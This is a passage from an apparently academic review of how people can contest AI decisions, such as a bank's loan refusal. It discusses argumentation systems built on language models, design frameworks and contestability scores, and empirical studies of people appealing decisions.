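She can respond by attacking the bank's new argument, for example with a statement showing that her debts are lower. If this attack has strength 0.9, the strength of the bank's argument drops from 0.7 to 0.07. The combined attack is then about 0.63, the claim rises to about 0.59, and she wins again.

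### Language models that supply the arguments

Someone still has to write the arguments and score them. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) use a language model for both. The model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In some versions, it also writes a second layer of arguments about those two. It then rates each argument, and DF-QuAD computes the result from the ratings. A person who disagrees can change a rating or add an argument. In one example, the system wrongly judged a claim to be false. When a user lowered the rating of a badly reasoned attack from 0.9 to 0.5, the answer changed to true.

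They tested the method on true-or-false claims adapted from three question sets, which cover common misconceptions, multi-step reasoning and medical board exams. Half the claims in each set were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. They compared the method with asking the model directly, asking it for a confidence score, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in steps before it answers. The table gives the average accuracy of the seven models on all three sets, with one layer of arguments.

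| Method | Misconceptions | Reasoning | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Confidence score | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Arguments, neutral base score for the claim | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Arguments, model's own base score for the claim | 74% | 66% | 58% |

When the model supplied its own base score, using arguments was only slightly less accurate than chain-of-thought prompting and about as accurate as using a confidence score alone. A second layer of arguments changed the averages by less than two percentage points. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so current ones would score higher, and the gaps between methods may differ.

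Several systems build on this work. *MArgE* combines arguments from several language models. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) is a public website where people can move a slider to change an argument's base score, add their own arguments, or upload documents for the model to draw on. It handles one yes-or-no question and one user at a time, so the applicant and the bank could not yet use it to argue with each other.

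In these systems, a correction affects only the current case. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, which is designed to carry corrections over to later cases. ArgEval uses a language model to draw general arguments for and against each treatment for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from four clinical guidelines. Each argument has conditions, such as the tumour's location. For a particular patient, ArgEval keeps only the arguments whose conditions hold and uses them to score each treatment. If a doctor corrects an argument, the correction applies to every later patient who meets the argument's conditions.

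ArgEval was tested on 360 invented patients and nine treatments, using labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version's scores matched 88 per cent of the labels, about the same as two language models that scored treatments directly (86 and 88 per cent). The measure is lenient, because a score of exactly 0.5 seems to match every label. Agreement ranged from 44 to 88 per cent across 16 versions, probably because a flaw in a general argument affects every patient it applies to. In a case study, corrections to a single case substantially improved the system's performance. A mistaken correction would presumably spread to other cases just as easily, so a bank using such a system could not let each applicant edit the arguments for everyone.

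### Whether the arguments caused the decision

Freedman and colleagues call the displayed arguments a faithful explanation because DF-QuAD computes the result from them. They contrast this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the steps a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer. Faithfulness is an advantage for the applicant because she can calculate exactly how the score will change if she rebuts an argument.

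However, before this calculation, the language model generated the arguments and assigned their strengths, and nothing in the network shows why the model rated her short credit history at 0.6 rather than 0.3.

The claim's base score is also a problem. When Freedman and colleagues set it to a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments counted, accuracy fell by an average of between 3 and 7 percentage points. Much of what the system gets right therefore comes from the model's initial opinion, for which it gives no reasons. In their example about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. With a neutral base score, the same arguments would have raised the claim only to 0.575, so the model must have given it a base score of about 0.71. An applicant would need to be able to contest this base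 score as well as the arguments.

The link is even weaker if a bank adds an argument system to its existing credit model. The model has already produced 0.73, and the new system searches for reasons to defend the refusal. These reasons may be good even if they played no part in the decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that contestability depends less on transparency than on an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. On this view, whether the applicant's debts justify a refusal should matter more to her than what happened inside the model.

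This is persuasive if she only wants to know whether the bank should lend to her. It is less persuasive if she suspects discrimination, because a model could respond to a proxy for ethnicity while the bank defends the result by citing her debts. Rebutting a reason also achieves nothing if the refusal never depended on it, so the bank would have to commit to changing the decision whenever its stated reasons fail.

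### Who sets the strengths

In our example, the applicant won at 0.60 and lost at 0.46 because of numbers that somebody chose. If she could set them, she would rate her own arguments at 1 and the bank's at 0. If the bank sets them, it can make any one of its arguments decisive. For example, when a claim starts at 0.5 and faces an attack of strength 1 that she cannot rebut, no amount of support can raise it above 0.5.

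*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) provides an algorithm for adjusting such numbers. Each attack or support also has a weight for its relevance, and the algorithm adjusts these weights until a claim reaches a chosen strength. It was tested on artificial networks. Adjusting the weights makes sense for film recommendations, where a viewer may care more about acting than about themes. In a dispute between two parties, it shows that a small change in weight can be enough to change the result. If the bank's argument about debts counted for 70 per cent of its strength instead of all of it, our applicant's claim would rise from 0.46 to just above 0.50.

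The number of arguments matters too, because DF-QuAD treats each one as a separate consideration. Before the bank mentioned her debts, our applicant was winning with a score of 0.60. If the bank had split its point about her credit history into two arguments, each rated 0.6, the combined attack would have been 0.84 and her claim would have fallen to 0.48. DF-QuAD doesn't detect that the two arguments make the same point, so a person has to.

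Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument in her favour, or adding a new one, never lowers the strength of her claim. But the proof does not guarantee that the strength will rise, let alone enough to change the decision. It also does not show how to choose the base scores. A neutral body could set them, perhaps after studying which facts predict repayment, and publish them before any appeal. This would limit manipulation, but the scores might not suit an unusual case like hers.

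### Whether a machine should decide the appeal

Sarra and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, both say that AI should not settle disputes over AI decisions. For Sarra, the judge must be equally distant from both sides, which a bank's own software is not when an applicant contests the bank's decision. Diakopoulos describes contestation as an argument over facts and norms that AI systems cannot and should not referee. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for her income, citing its policy of responsible lending. She may reply that its figures are wrong, or that a norm of fair lending should override the policy. A program can often check the figures, but choosing between the norms requires a judgment about what lenders owe people.

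Diakopoulos also stresses power. Organisations may withhold information, deny responsibility or delay, but courts and regulators can sometimes compel them to answer. An argument system can record that the bank has not replied, but it cannot make the bank reply unless a law or contract makes its findings binding. Much the same is true of a human reviewer without authority.

There is still a good case for automated review, partly because it is cheap. An equally accurate automated review that cost €1, instead of the €150 in the earlier example, would pay for itself if more than one review in 400 led to a good loan, compared with three in eight at €150. The bank could then check every refusal, including those of people who would never appeal, and applicants could get an answer in minutes rather than months. A published rule such as DF-QuAD also gives the same result whenever the arguments and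 scores are the same, and both sides can recalculate it. Human reviewers may disagree with one another or just follow the model's score.

Reviewing software could also have some independence if an ombudsman ran it and kept it separate from the bank's model. *Designing for Contestation* asks whether an algorithmic review would produce the same decision as the original. It would if it used the same model and data, but a separate system that considered the applicant's evidence could reach a different decision.

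These advantages are greatest when the two sides agree on the rules and dispute only the facts. They are much smaller when the applicant challenges the threshold or the list of acceptable arguments, since both are fixed in the software. Where Article 22 entitles the applicant to human intervention, automated review could precede human review but not replace it.

A sensible compromise would let software grant appeals but not reject them. If the applicant proves that her debts are €8,500 and her score rises to 0.82, the software could approve the loan at once. An appeal based on her repayments abroad would go to a person with the authority to weigh them. LINC's *Human supervision and decision-support* (2024) discusses such "hybrid" arrangements, which combine computing power with human judgment. But reviewers would know that the software had granted none of the cases they saw, and might take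 this as a reason to refuse. The bank could reduce this effect by including some cases that the software would have granted.

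## Design frameworks and how far they have been tested

Even with a good way of exchanging arguments, the bank has to create an appeal form, keep records for reviewers to consult, hire the reviewers and decide what they may change. A design framework could help the bank do this, because it sets out what contestability requires and how to provide it. Two frameworks cover the whole life of a system. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) lists what a team should build and what it should do at each stage of development. Moreira and colleagues offer a longer list of criteria and a score between 0 and 1 for how contestable a system is.

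### Five design features and six practices

Alfrink's group searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for articles and conference papers from 2016 to 2021 that mentioned AI, design, and contestation or a related word such as "dispute" or "dissent". The group discarded papers about competitions and kept those that discussed properties a designer could act on. It then looked for more papers among those that the selected papers cited or were cited by. It extracted the passages on what makes a system contestable, grouped similar ones, and labelled each group. This produced five design features, which are parts of a system that help people contest it, and six development practices.

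| Design feature | Who creates or uses it | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers create them to constrain the system | Another organisation's model checks each refusal and sends disagreements to a person |
| Interactive controls | Staff who operate the system, and sometimes decision subjects | A loan officer can override the score, and an applicant can add missing facts |
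| Explanations | Mainly decision subjects | The letter gives the debts and threshold the bank used, and says why it thinks the refusal was right |
| Intervention requests | Decision subjects and third parties | An applicant or her debt adviser can ask a person to review the refusal |
| Tools for scrutiny | Decision subjects and third parties | The bank publishes the model's error rates beside those of its loan officers |

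The practices are ordered by the stages of a system's life. Before deciding whether to automate its lending, the bank should try to anticipate harm and make contestability a condition for accepting the system. Alfrink calls these measures ex-ante safeguards. When the bank designs the model and collects training data, it should take an agonistic approach, in which borrowers and developers argue about how the data should represent a borrower. The argument should continue over time, because a single consultation can become a formality.

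Quality assurance during development includes testing for bias and letting applicants and loan officers try the system. After the launch, the bank should monitor the results and use corrections and appeals to find faults. Risk mitigation, which mostly means teaching people how the system works and where it fails, continues throughout, as does third-party oversight by regulators and civil society groups.

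### What the framework settles at the bank

If the bank had followed all of this advice before our applicant applied, she would know that software had refused her and that she could challenge the refusal. She could send proof of the repayments she had made abroad, and either she or her debt adviser could speak to a reviewer directly. The reviewer would have the authority to reverse the decision. Software would not handle her challenge alone, because Alfrink's group accepts Sarra's view that contesting requires an exchange of reasons with a person. She could also join other refused applicants in a collective challenge, which Article 22 does not mention.

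The bank would still have to decide how many reviewers to hire. If it refuses 15,000 people a month and 2 per cent appeal, reviewing the 300 appeals at 45 minutes each would take 225 hours, which would require about two full-time reviewers. If a clearer letter raised the share who appeal to 10 per cent, the bank would need about eight. The framework recommends channels that are clear, accessible, affordable and efficient, but clarity and accessibility tend to bring in more appeals, which the bank can handle only by hiring more people or spending less time on each case.

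The framework sets no deadline more specific than "efficient," and it also leaves the grounds for an appeal open. Borrowers could dispute the 0.80 threshold while the bank is designing the system, but the framework does not specify whether an applicant can dispute it later, when she asks for a review.

The framework also does not set a standard of review, which a reviewer needs before changing a decision. Suppose the reviewer thinks that ten years of repayments abroad make our applicant a borderline case. A reviewer who decides the application afresh might lend to her, while one who asks only whether the refusal was reasonable would let it stand. The bank has followed the framework either way, because both reviewers listened to her and had the authority to reverse the decision.

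Finally, the framework does not rank its eleven recommendations, so a bank that can afford only some of them cannot tell from it whether an outside model or two more reviewers would help its applicants more.

Alfrink's group acknowledges many of these limits. The framework rests on a small number of academic papers, many of which do not draw on tested interventions. The group describes most of the papers as "context-free", meaning they address no particular setting. It gives no directions for using the framework and leaves validation to later work. The group expects the framework to suit local government, where it does much of its research, but not decisions that leave a person little time to intervene, such as those of a self-driving car.

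The group also warns that relying on procedures for resolving disputes could give designers cover for negligence. A bank might launch a carelessly built model and leave its applicants to find the mistakes. As a remedy, the group proposes making the organisation account for every earlier decision that led to the dispute, which requires it to have kept records of those decisions.

### Dimensions, clusters and a formal definition

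Moreira and colleagues reviewed 92 works on contestability, using a language model to extract definitions and criteria for people to analyse. They arrived at 21 criteria and assigned each to one of four dimensions (human-centred, technical, legal or organisational) according to its main focus. They also grouped the criteria into five clusters:

- **Structural preconditions:** people can find, understand and afford the appeal process, in their own language and by telephone or in person as well as online.
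- **Process integrity:** explanations show how to challenge a decision, a challenge can change the outcome, and nobody suffers retaliation for making one.
- **Governance:** the organisation keeps secure records, names the people responsible, admits outside regulators and justifies any limits on what people may contest.
- **Adaptation:** the organisation learns from challenges, looks for barriers that discourage them, and designs the process with the people affected.
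- **Supportive infrastructure:** the process protects privacy, resists tampering and produces published statistics.

Moreira and colleagues provide a grid to show how much of this a given system needs, based on its reliance on AI and the required level of contestability. The grid is hard to apply to lending because it places credit scoring under medium reliance and high contestability, but mortgage approval under high reliance and medium contestability. A separate case study treats credit scoring as medium-risk, but the questionnaire adopts the risk categories of the EU AI Act, which lists creditworthiness assessments as high-risk.

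The mathematical definition has two levels. At the explanation level, every decision must come with an explanation that each stakeholder, given their abilities, can turn into a challenge. This is a demanding condition. The system-level condition is much weaker. Let A be the system, so that A(x) is its decision on input x. The condition is:

for every stakeholder s, there is some input x and some challenge c such that c succeeds against A(x)

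Suppose a bank reverses a refusal only if a clerk mistyped the applicant's date of birth. Each applicant would succeed on some input, namely an application with the wrong date of birth, so the bank meets the condition. But our applicant's date of birth is correct, so her challenge would fail however strong her evidence is. A better condition would require that, for every wrong decision about a person, the person can make a challenge that succeeds.

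Moreira and colleagues combine the two levels with a third term, the success rate of the stakeholder who succeeds least often. This term, at least, depends on what happens to people who appeal. But they give no values for the weights of the three terms, and the score they calculate in practice does not include success rates.

### Scoring a hospital

The Contestability Assessment Score comes from a questionnaire about eight properties of a system. The assessor divides the points for each property by the maximum, multiplies the result by the property's weight and adds up the eight products:

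score = sum of (weight × points ÷ maximum points)

The main example is an AI system that helps a hospital's radiologists diagnose disease from chest X-rays. It predicts whether disease is present and shows a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. Clinicians can object to a prediction, but patients have no formal appeal, and the hospital does not tell them they have a right to contest. Moreira and colleagues score the system as it stands, after changes they consider highly feasible, and after changes they consider moderately feasible.

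| Property | Weight | Current points | After highly feasible changes | After moderately feasible changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 5 | 6 |
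| Quality of explanations | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 25 | 35 |
| **Published total** | 1.00 | 0.551 | 0.622 | 0.927 |
| **Corrected total** | 1.00 | 0.551 | 0.622 | 0.867 |

The last column contains a mistake. It gives openness 1 point of 2, which is worth 0.06, but adds the full 0.12 to the total. With the points as printed, the total should be 0.867. (If the hospital should have received 2 points, 0.927 is correct.)

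More troubling, a system with no formal appeal for patients scores above 0.5. The score includes 0.12 for safeguards, 0.072 for records that only IT staff can see, and 0.15 for heatmaps that patients find hard to interpret.

The highly feasible changes include a formal appeals process and telling patients about their rights. These would probably matter most to a patient with a wrong diagnosis, but openness stays at 1 point, the level at which only experts can contest decisions. The whole increase of 0.071 comes from learning from feedback (0.05) and making contestation easier (0.021).

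### High scores without appeals

A bank that refuses to hear any challenge could still score 0.81. Such a bank might use a simple scorecard that anyone can follow, explain it well, let applicants see its records, have safeguards against harmful errors, hire outside auditors and regularly update the scorecard in response to staff feedback. It would score zero for openness and for ease of contestation, losing 0.12 and 0.07, and get full marks for everything else. If the assessor also gave it zero for adaptivity, because it cannot learn from challenges it never receives, it would still score 0.71. Both totals are well above that of the hospital, where clinicians can at least object.

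Moreira and colleagues invite others to choose different weights as long as they keep the same order of priority, but a completely closed system could still score above 0.75 under any such weights. That order prevents openness from weighing more than explainability, traceability or safeguards, and ease from weighing more than adaptivity, auditing or quality of explanations, so openness and ease together account for less than a quarter of the total.

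The opposite case produces an equally awkward score. Suppose another bank uses an opaque model and gives no explanations, but lets anyone appeal, meets all ten criteria for ease and corrects individual mistakes when people report them. If it scores zero on everything else, its total is 0.12 + 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.24.

A weighted sum lets one property compensate for another, which is a problem when some properties depend on others. Moreira and colleagues recognise these dependencies and give higher weights to the properties they consider more basic, but other properties can still compensate when a basic one is missing. For example, an outside audit may improve the model, but it does not give a refused applicant anywhere to send her evidence. A simple fix would be to set the whole score to zero when nobody can contest a decision.

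The weights also affect which improvements an organisation has reason to make. Each of the ten criteria for ease, such as free appeals or a route to a higher level of review, is worth 0.007. Replacing internal auditors with external ones is worth 0.05, about as much as seven of those criteria. If the hospital opened appeals to patients and met all ten criteria, its score would rise by 0.116. Switching to a model that is explainable by design would add 0.15 without giving patients a way to appeal.

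Explainability and the quality of explanations together account for 0.37 of the score. In Stewart's legal disputes, access to evidence seemed to matter more than a detailed explanation, which gives some reason to doubt this emphasis.

### What practitioners would need

In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) distinguish frameworks, which deal with what to aim for and why, from tools, which set out how to do it. They observe that much of the advice on responsible AI is too general to act on, while some is so narrow that it covers only one technical measure. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies for *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* and found that people who work on responsible AI in companies have limited training, uneven support from their organisations and few methods that suit their daily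 work.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes five requirements for a usable method of evaluating AI. The method should examine both how an organisation built a system and what the system does, cover every stage and everyone involved, give clear instructions, recommend specific improvements, and come with evidence that it is usable and effective. Alfrink's framework does well at covering stages and people, since it links its design features to people and its practices to stages. Moreira and colleagues provide a questionnaire with scoring instructions, and recommendations for each case. Neither framework comes with evidence that it is both usable and effective.

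Guidance for contestability must also be specific enough for the person who handles the appeal. A new reviewer at the bank who opens our applicant's letter needs to know which objections to consider, what evidence to collect, what question to answer, what remedies are available and when to reply. Moreira and colleagues' questionnaire checks whether some of these rules exist but does not supply them. It awards a point for clear timelines, so a bank that promised an answer within a year would earn the same point as one that promised it within a week.

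A general framework could reasonably leave these details out, since they may have to differ between a loan and a diagnosis. Moreira and colleagues call for versions for particular fields, and clinical frameworks already offer some. In the meantime, each bank has to write the missing rules itself.

### Whether two assessors would agree

Validation is evidence that a framework has its intended effect, or that a score tracks the quality it is meant to measure. The simplest test of a score is to have several people assess the same system independently. Moreira and colleagues report no such test and acknowledge that their score relies on subjective assessments.

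Moreira and colleagues' own loan example suggests how far assessors could differ. In it, a bank automates its decisions on personal loans, gives brief explanations and accepts appeals through an English-language website. The printed score is 0.44, but the rows of the table add up to 0.513. The main text defines safeguards as protecting people who contest a decision from retaliation or harm, whereas the questionnaire defines them as preventing harmful decisions. The bank receives full marks for safeguards although it offers no guarantee against retaliation. An assessor who applied the main text's definition could give it zero for safeguards, which would lower the total from 0.513 to 0.393.

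The scoring of openness is also ambiguous. The bank receives 1 point because only applicants can start a challenge, but the questionnaire awards 2 points if end-users can contest decisions. An assessor who counted applicants as end-users would give the bank a score of 0.573. Two careful assessors could therefore score the same bank 0.18 apart even if they agreed on the facts.

Similar checklists have had this problem in practice. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud tested an EU expert group's checklist for trustworthy AI. The three researchers and the company using the system each assessed a system that recommends products on a Norwegian marketplace for used goods. Although the researchers had first practised on one part of the checklist and compared notes, the transparency scores ranged from 0, given by one researcher,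 to about 4, given by the company. The company had bought the system from a supplier and could not answer some of the questions about how it worked. A bank that buys its credit scores would have the same difficulty.

Better agreement is possible if assessors judge specific documents. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a test in which two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. Their scores matched in 60 per cent of cases and were within one point of each other in 96.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalised large differences. Many disagreements arose when a project's documents described a security check but nothing showed that the project enforced it. Someone assessing an appeals process would often face the same difficulty, since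 a bank's policy may promise a human review that rarely takes place.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers scoring published reports on AI systems gave identical scores in 85.4 per cent of 390 double-checked judgments. Moreira and colleagues could probably improve agreement between scorers by specifying which document or record earns each point.

### Whether a higher score means more corrected decisions

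Assessors might agree on a score that is unrelated to whether appeals work. To test the score, researchers would have to score many organisations and check whether those with higher scores correct more of their wrong decisions. The three systems that Moreira and colleagues scored are far too few for this test.

The share of appeals that succeed would be a poor measure of how well an appeal process corrects wrong decisions. Suppose two banks each wrongly refuse 1,000 people. At the first bank, 50 of them appeal and 40 win. At the second, 400 appeal and 200 win. The first bank has the higher success rate among these appeals, 80 per cent against 50, but it corrects only 4 per cent of its wrong refusals, while the second corrects 20 per cent. Researchers should also count the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse, because otherwise a bank could score well by granting every appeal.

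Since nobody can observe which refused applicants would have repaid, researchers could study errors in the record. They might recruit volunteers whose files contain a proven mistake, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, and measure how many get a refusal reversed and how long it takes. This would show whether the appeals process can handle the easiest cases, but it would not test appeals against the model or the threshold.

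### Whether the framework helps the people who use it

A framework may also influence the people who build systems, which is the main purpose of Alfrink's. Testing this requires comparing teams that use the framework with teams that do not. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, distinguish usability (how easily people can use a tool) from effectiveness (how far using it causes the intended result). Designers might find a framework clear and pleasant to use and still build an appeal process that does not correct wrong decisions.

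Berman and colleagues recommend starting with a theory of change, a series of steps by which a tool would achieve its goal. For Alfrink's framework, the steps might be that designers read it and plan a channel for appeals, their managers pay for the channel, the bank opens it, refused applicants use it, and reviewers correct the bank's mistakes. Most of these steps depend on people who will never read the framework, so a study of designers alone would test only the first.

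A fair experiment could randomly assign 20 teams to use the framework and 20 to use the official guidelines on Article 22. Both groups should have equal time, because a day spent thinking about appeals might itself improve a design. Volunteers with known errors in their records could then try the processes the teams designed. Berman and colleagues warn that participants recruited through researchers' own networks may be unusually committed to responsible AI, which would make a tool seem more effective than it is. They also recommend studying whole teams, since a designer who likes a framework may still fail to persuade a manager.

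As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested either framework in any of these ways. Alfrink later explored how city practitioners respond to the idea of contestable systems. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* evaluates, with social counsellors, an interface for explaining and contesting decisions, and finds that human intervention remains crucial. Because it covers only one design, it does not show whether either framework would have led to a better one.

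Many other tools for responsible AI also lack testing. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 226 such tools and found mention of a usability or effectiveness check for only 36.3 per cent, or about 82. They counted even hypothetical case studies as checks, so the share with evidence from real use is presumably lower. Berman and colleagues analysed 37 publications on 27 tools and found that only four discussed effectiveness directly. Most of the evaluations were small studies of whether people could use a tool as its designers intended.

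Kim and colleagues went further than most in testing their own method for evaluating AI. They applied it to a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed 11 people who built, managed or used these systems. They also asked six experts for their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. They describe the results as early evidence and say that a true test of effectiveness would need a randomised study over several years. None of the 11 interviewees represented the people affected by the systems, whom a study of contestability would need to include.

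### Using an untested framework

Demanding a randomised trial before anyone publishes a framework would be unreasonable. Berman and colleagues cite Greenberg and Buxton's argument that an early sketch of a new approach does not need the same evaluation as a working prototype, and warn that too narrow a focus on evaluation can suppress innovation. Alfrink's framework resembles such a sketch because it is meant to suggest possible designs without fully prescribing them, and a bank has to build something based on it before anyone can run a test.

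A list can also help people notice what they have forgotten. The bank's designers might have planned an online form without thinking of applicants who need a telephone line, or of debt advisers who appeal on behalf of others. These omissions are cheap to fix at the design stage. If a recommendation proves useless, the bank has wasted some money but probably has not harmed its applicants. Tokas and colleagues found the EU checklist useful as a prompt for discussion, even though its scores varied too much to serve as objective measurements. The company, however, called the analysis "very little useful" for evaluating its product, because many of the questions seemed to suit firms that develop their own algorithms.

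This defence works less well for a score. A team that reads a list still has to decide whether each item makes sense for its own applicants, but people are more likely to skip that step when they are given a number. Moreira and colleagues present their score as a way to compare systems and align them with regulation. If a regulator accepted 0.70 as a pass mark, the bank that hears no appeals could pass with 0.81 or 0.71, while the one that lets anyone appeal would fail with 0.24. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that unvalidated tools can create a false sense of assurance, which in this case would harm the applicants.

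The bank can still use the questionnaire if it leaves out the total. It could publish its answers for each of the eight properties, the supporting documents and the assessor's name. The applicant could then see whether the bank hears appeals, which the total does not show.

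## What studies of people and institutions have found

Nobody appears to have tested the two design frameworks, but researchers have studied several of the questions the frameworks leave open. Researchers have asked people how they would like to challenge a decision, tested whether being able to challenge it makes the process seem fairer, interviewed experts on regulation, and followed public disputes with companies and governments. Many participants gave opinions about imaginary decisions, and far fewer had challenged a real one.

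### What people want from an appeal

Submissions on Australia's AI principles show what organisations expect of contestability. The government received more than 130 and published 116. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 and found no clear differences between sectors. In a summary for the University of Melbourne, they report general support for making contestability a separate principle, though some submitters would have placed it under fairness or accountability. Many doubted that an unenforceable principle would be useful. Many also asked the government to specify who may contest a decision, what they may contest and how a review should run.

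Our bank faced much the same questions under Article 22. Some of the organisations that asked these questions will probably have to run appeals themselves, so the lack of guidance is a practical problem for them. But most of the submissions came from universities and companies, so they are weak evidence of what a refused applicant would want.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. Each read a fictional letter from their own city saying that they had rented illegally, could be fined up to €21,750, and had six weeks to object by telephone. The scenario was based on a system that Amsterdam had designed to estimate how likely a reported home was to be an illegal holiday rental. As of January 2024, the city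 had not put the system into use.

All 21 participants wanted to know why the city had flagged them. An information sheet listed the features that had raised their score, such as the street code (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5), but they needed to know which rule they had supposedly broken and what evidence the city had. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. With that information, they could accept the warning, produce a licence, or insist that they had never rented out the home. The last would be the hardest, because it is difficult to prove that no guests ever came. Some participants wanted to question the system as well as its result, but only in that last situation.

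Participants' interest in the system also depended on what they could do with the information. Those who knew little about AI mostly didn't care how the model worked. Those with more technical knowledge asked about the data, and the people who wanted to examine the model and its development had mostly worked on fairness in AI. A city could serve all of them by giving a short reason first and more detail on request.

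Many participants wanted an independent third party to help them, ideally someone with both legal and technical knowledge. They thought a challenge to the system itself would work better if a group brought it. They agreed that correcting the city's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for their time. One would have preferred city employees to contest the software's output before sending any letters.

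All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the threat they faced was hypothetical. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview. Since some participants thought of objections only after reading it, people who received a real letter might contest less than these participants did.

### Challenging a decision with little power

In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) studied people with real applications, although no algorithms were in use. They interviewed members of the Irula, a marginalised Indigenous group, who were applying for land deeds near Chennai, India. They also interviewed people around Boston, in the United States, who had applied for housing assistance or risked losing it. They spoke to 44 people in total, including the officials, lawyers, case managers and charity workers involved.

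The housing authority refused one Boston applicant priority status, but she won on appeal because a case manager understood the refusal and guided her through the process. Afterwards, she said she still didn't understand why she had been refused. She also said she would not appeal again, because she was an immigrant, felt grateful to be in the country and did not want to bother anybody.

Lawyers also helped by knowing which facts counted. One explained that tenants facing the loss of their housing assistance often just apologise and promise that it won't happen again. A lawyer would instead show that the tenant was being treated for anxiety and depression, and that a doctor would review the medication. The tenant might mention the same illness without knowing that it could support a legal defence.

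Near Chennai, officials sometimes claimed they had never received an application. Workers from a local charity had applicants keep dated copies, asked officials to sign them at each follow-up meeting, and used India's right-to-information law to find applications that had stalled. In one village, families had repeatedly requested a water supply without getting one, and a local leader connected it immediately after the charity's lawyer intervened. Complaining could also be dangerous. Residents of another village said a leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they hadn't supported him in an election.

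A free and easily found appeal form would have done little about these problems. It would not have shown the Boston tenants which facts to mention or protected the villagers from an angry official. An interface for helpers, like the one for social counsellors in *Humans in the Contestability Loop*, would suit people who rely on someone else to make their case.

However, the researchers found many of their applicants through the charity, lawyers and case managers, so they probably met more people who had help than a random sample would have. This may make helpers seem more necessary than they are for most applicants. Karusala and colleagues also acknowledge that introducing an algorithm could change how officials and applicants behave.

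### Whether the right to appeal makes a process seem fairer

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment with 267 people on how explanations, human oversight and a right to contest decisions affect perceptions of fairness. Participants read about a fictional lender that used an algorithm to approve loans, either for a holiday or for a home. The descriptions differed in whether they included these three features. Participants rated how fairly the lender informed people (informational fairness), how fair its procedure was (procedural fairness), and how fair the process was overall.

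Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness, and the right to contest raised ratings of procedural fairness. People who gave higher ratings on either scale also tended to consider the whole process fairer. There was no evidence that human oversight or how much was at stake in the loan made a difference, though the study could have missed small effects. The paper also cites an earlier experiment on social media appeals, in which none of the designs tested improved perceived fairness.

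In the study's exploratory analyses, participants could still give low ratings to their chance to be heard and to influence the outcome, even when the lender offered an appeal. Human oversight may also have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. A loan officer who can consider someone's circumstances can also treat two similar people differently, and participants' comments reflected this tension.

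A bank could reasonably conclude that offering an appeal will improve people's opinion of its procedure. But the participants had not applied for a loan, and none of them went through the appeal. The experiment also compared a process that offered an appeal with one that did not, so it leaves open whether people would be able to tell a real appeal from an imitation.

### Whom people want as a reviewer

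Participants in the holiday-rental interviews generally preferred a human reviewer. They thought a person could deal with unclear cases, whereas software could not change the result. Many wanted the reviewer to be both an expert in AI and a good listener. Karusala and colleagues report similar findings from two later studies by Lyons and others, from 2022 and 2023, in which human review appealed to people because it seemed to offer more opportunity for dialogue and influence than algorithmic review.

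In a second experiment, reported in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people about the original decision maker. Participants read that a city would look for illegal holiday rentals using either software alone or software and a person working together. The descriptions also varied in whether the software followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities, and whether its data were public.

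Participants considered the mixed arrangement more able and better intentioned than software alone, and possibly more principled. Those who thought the decision maker was able and principled also tended to think the process was fair. Neither the type of model nor the source of its data had a clear effect by itself.

This seems to conflict with the loan experiment, in which human oversight made no detectable difference. The two are hard to compare because the lender's employee checked only the software's low-confidence decisions, and a city enforcing its rules differs from a bank choosing customers. In another study, Wang and colleagues found no clear difference even when a person supervised every decision. People may therefore care less about whether a person is involved than about what they think that person can do.

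Neither experiment tested who should hear an appeal. *The role of review bodies in AI contestation in fostering customer trust* (2025), a conference abstract that gives no results, describes research that would compare human, AI and mixed reviewers inside and outside the organisation.

### Whether reviewers correct mistakes

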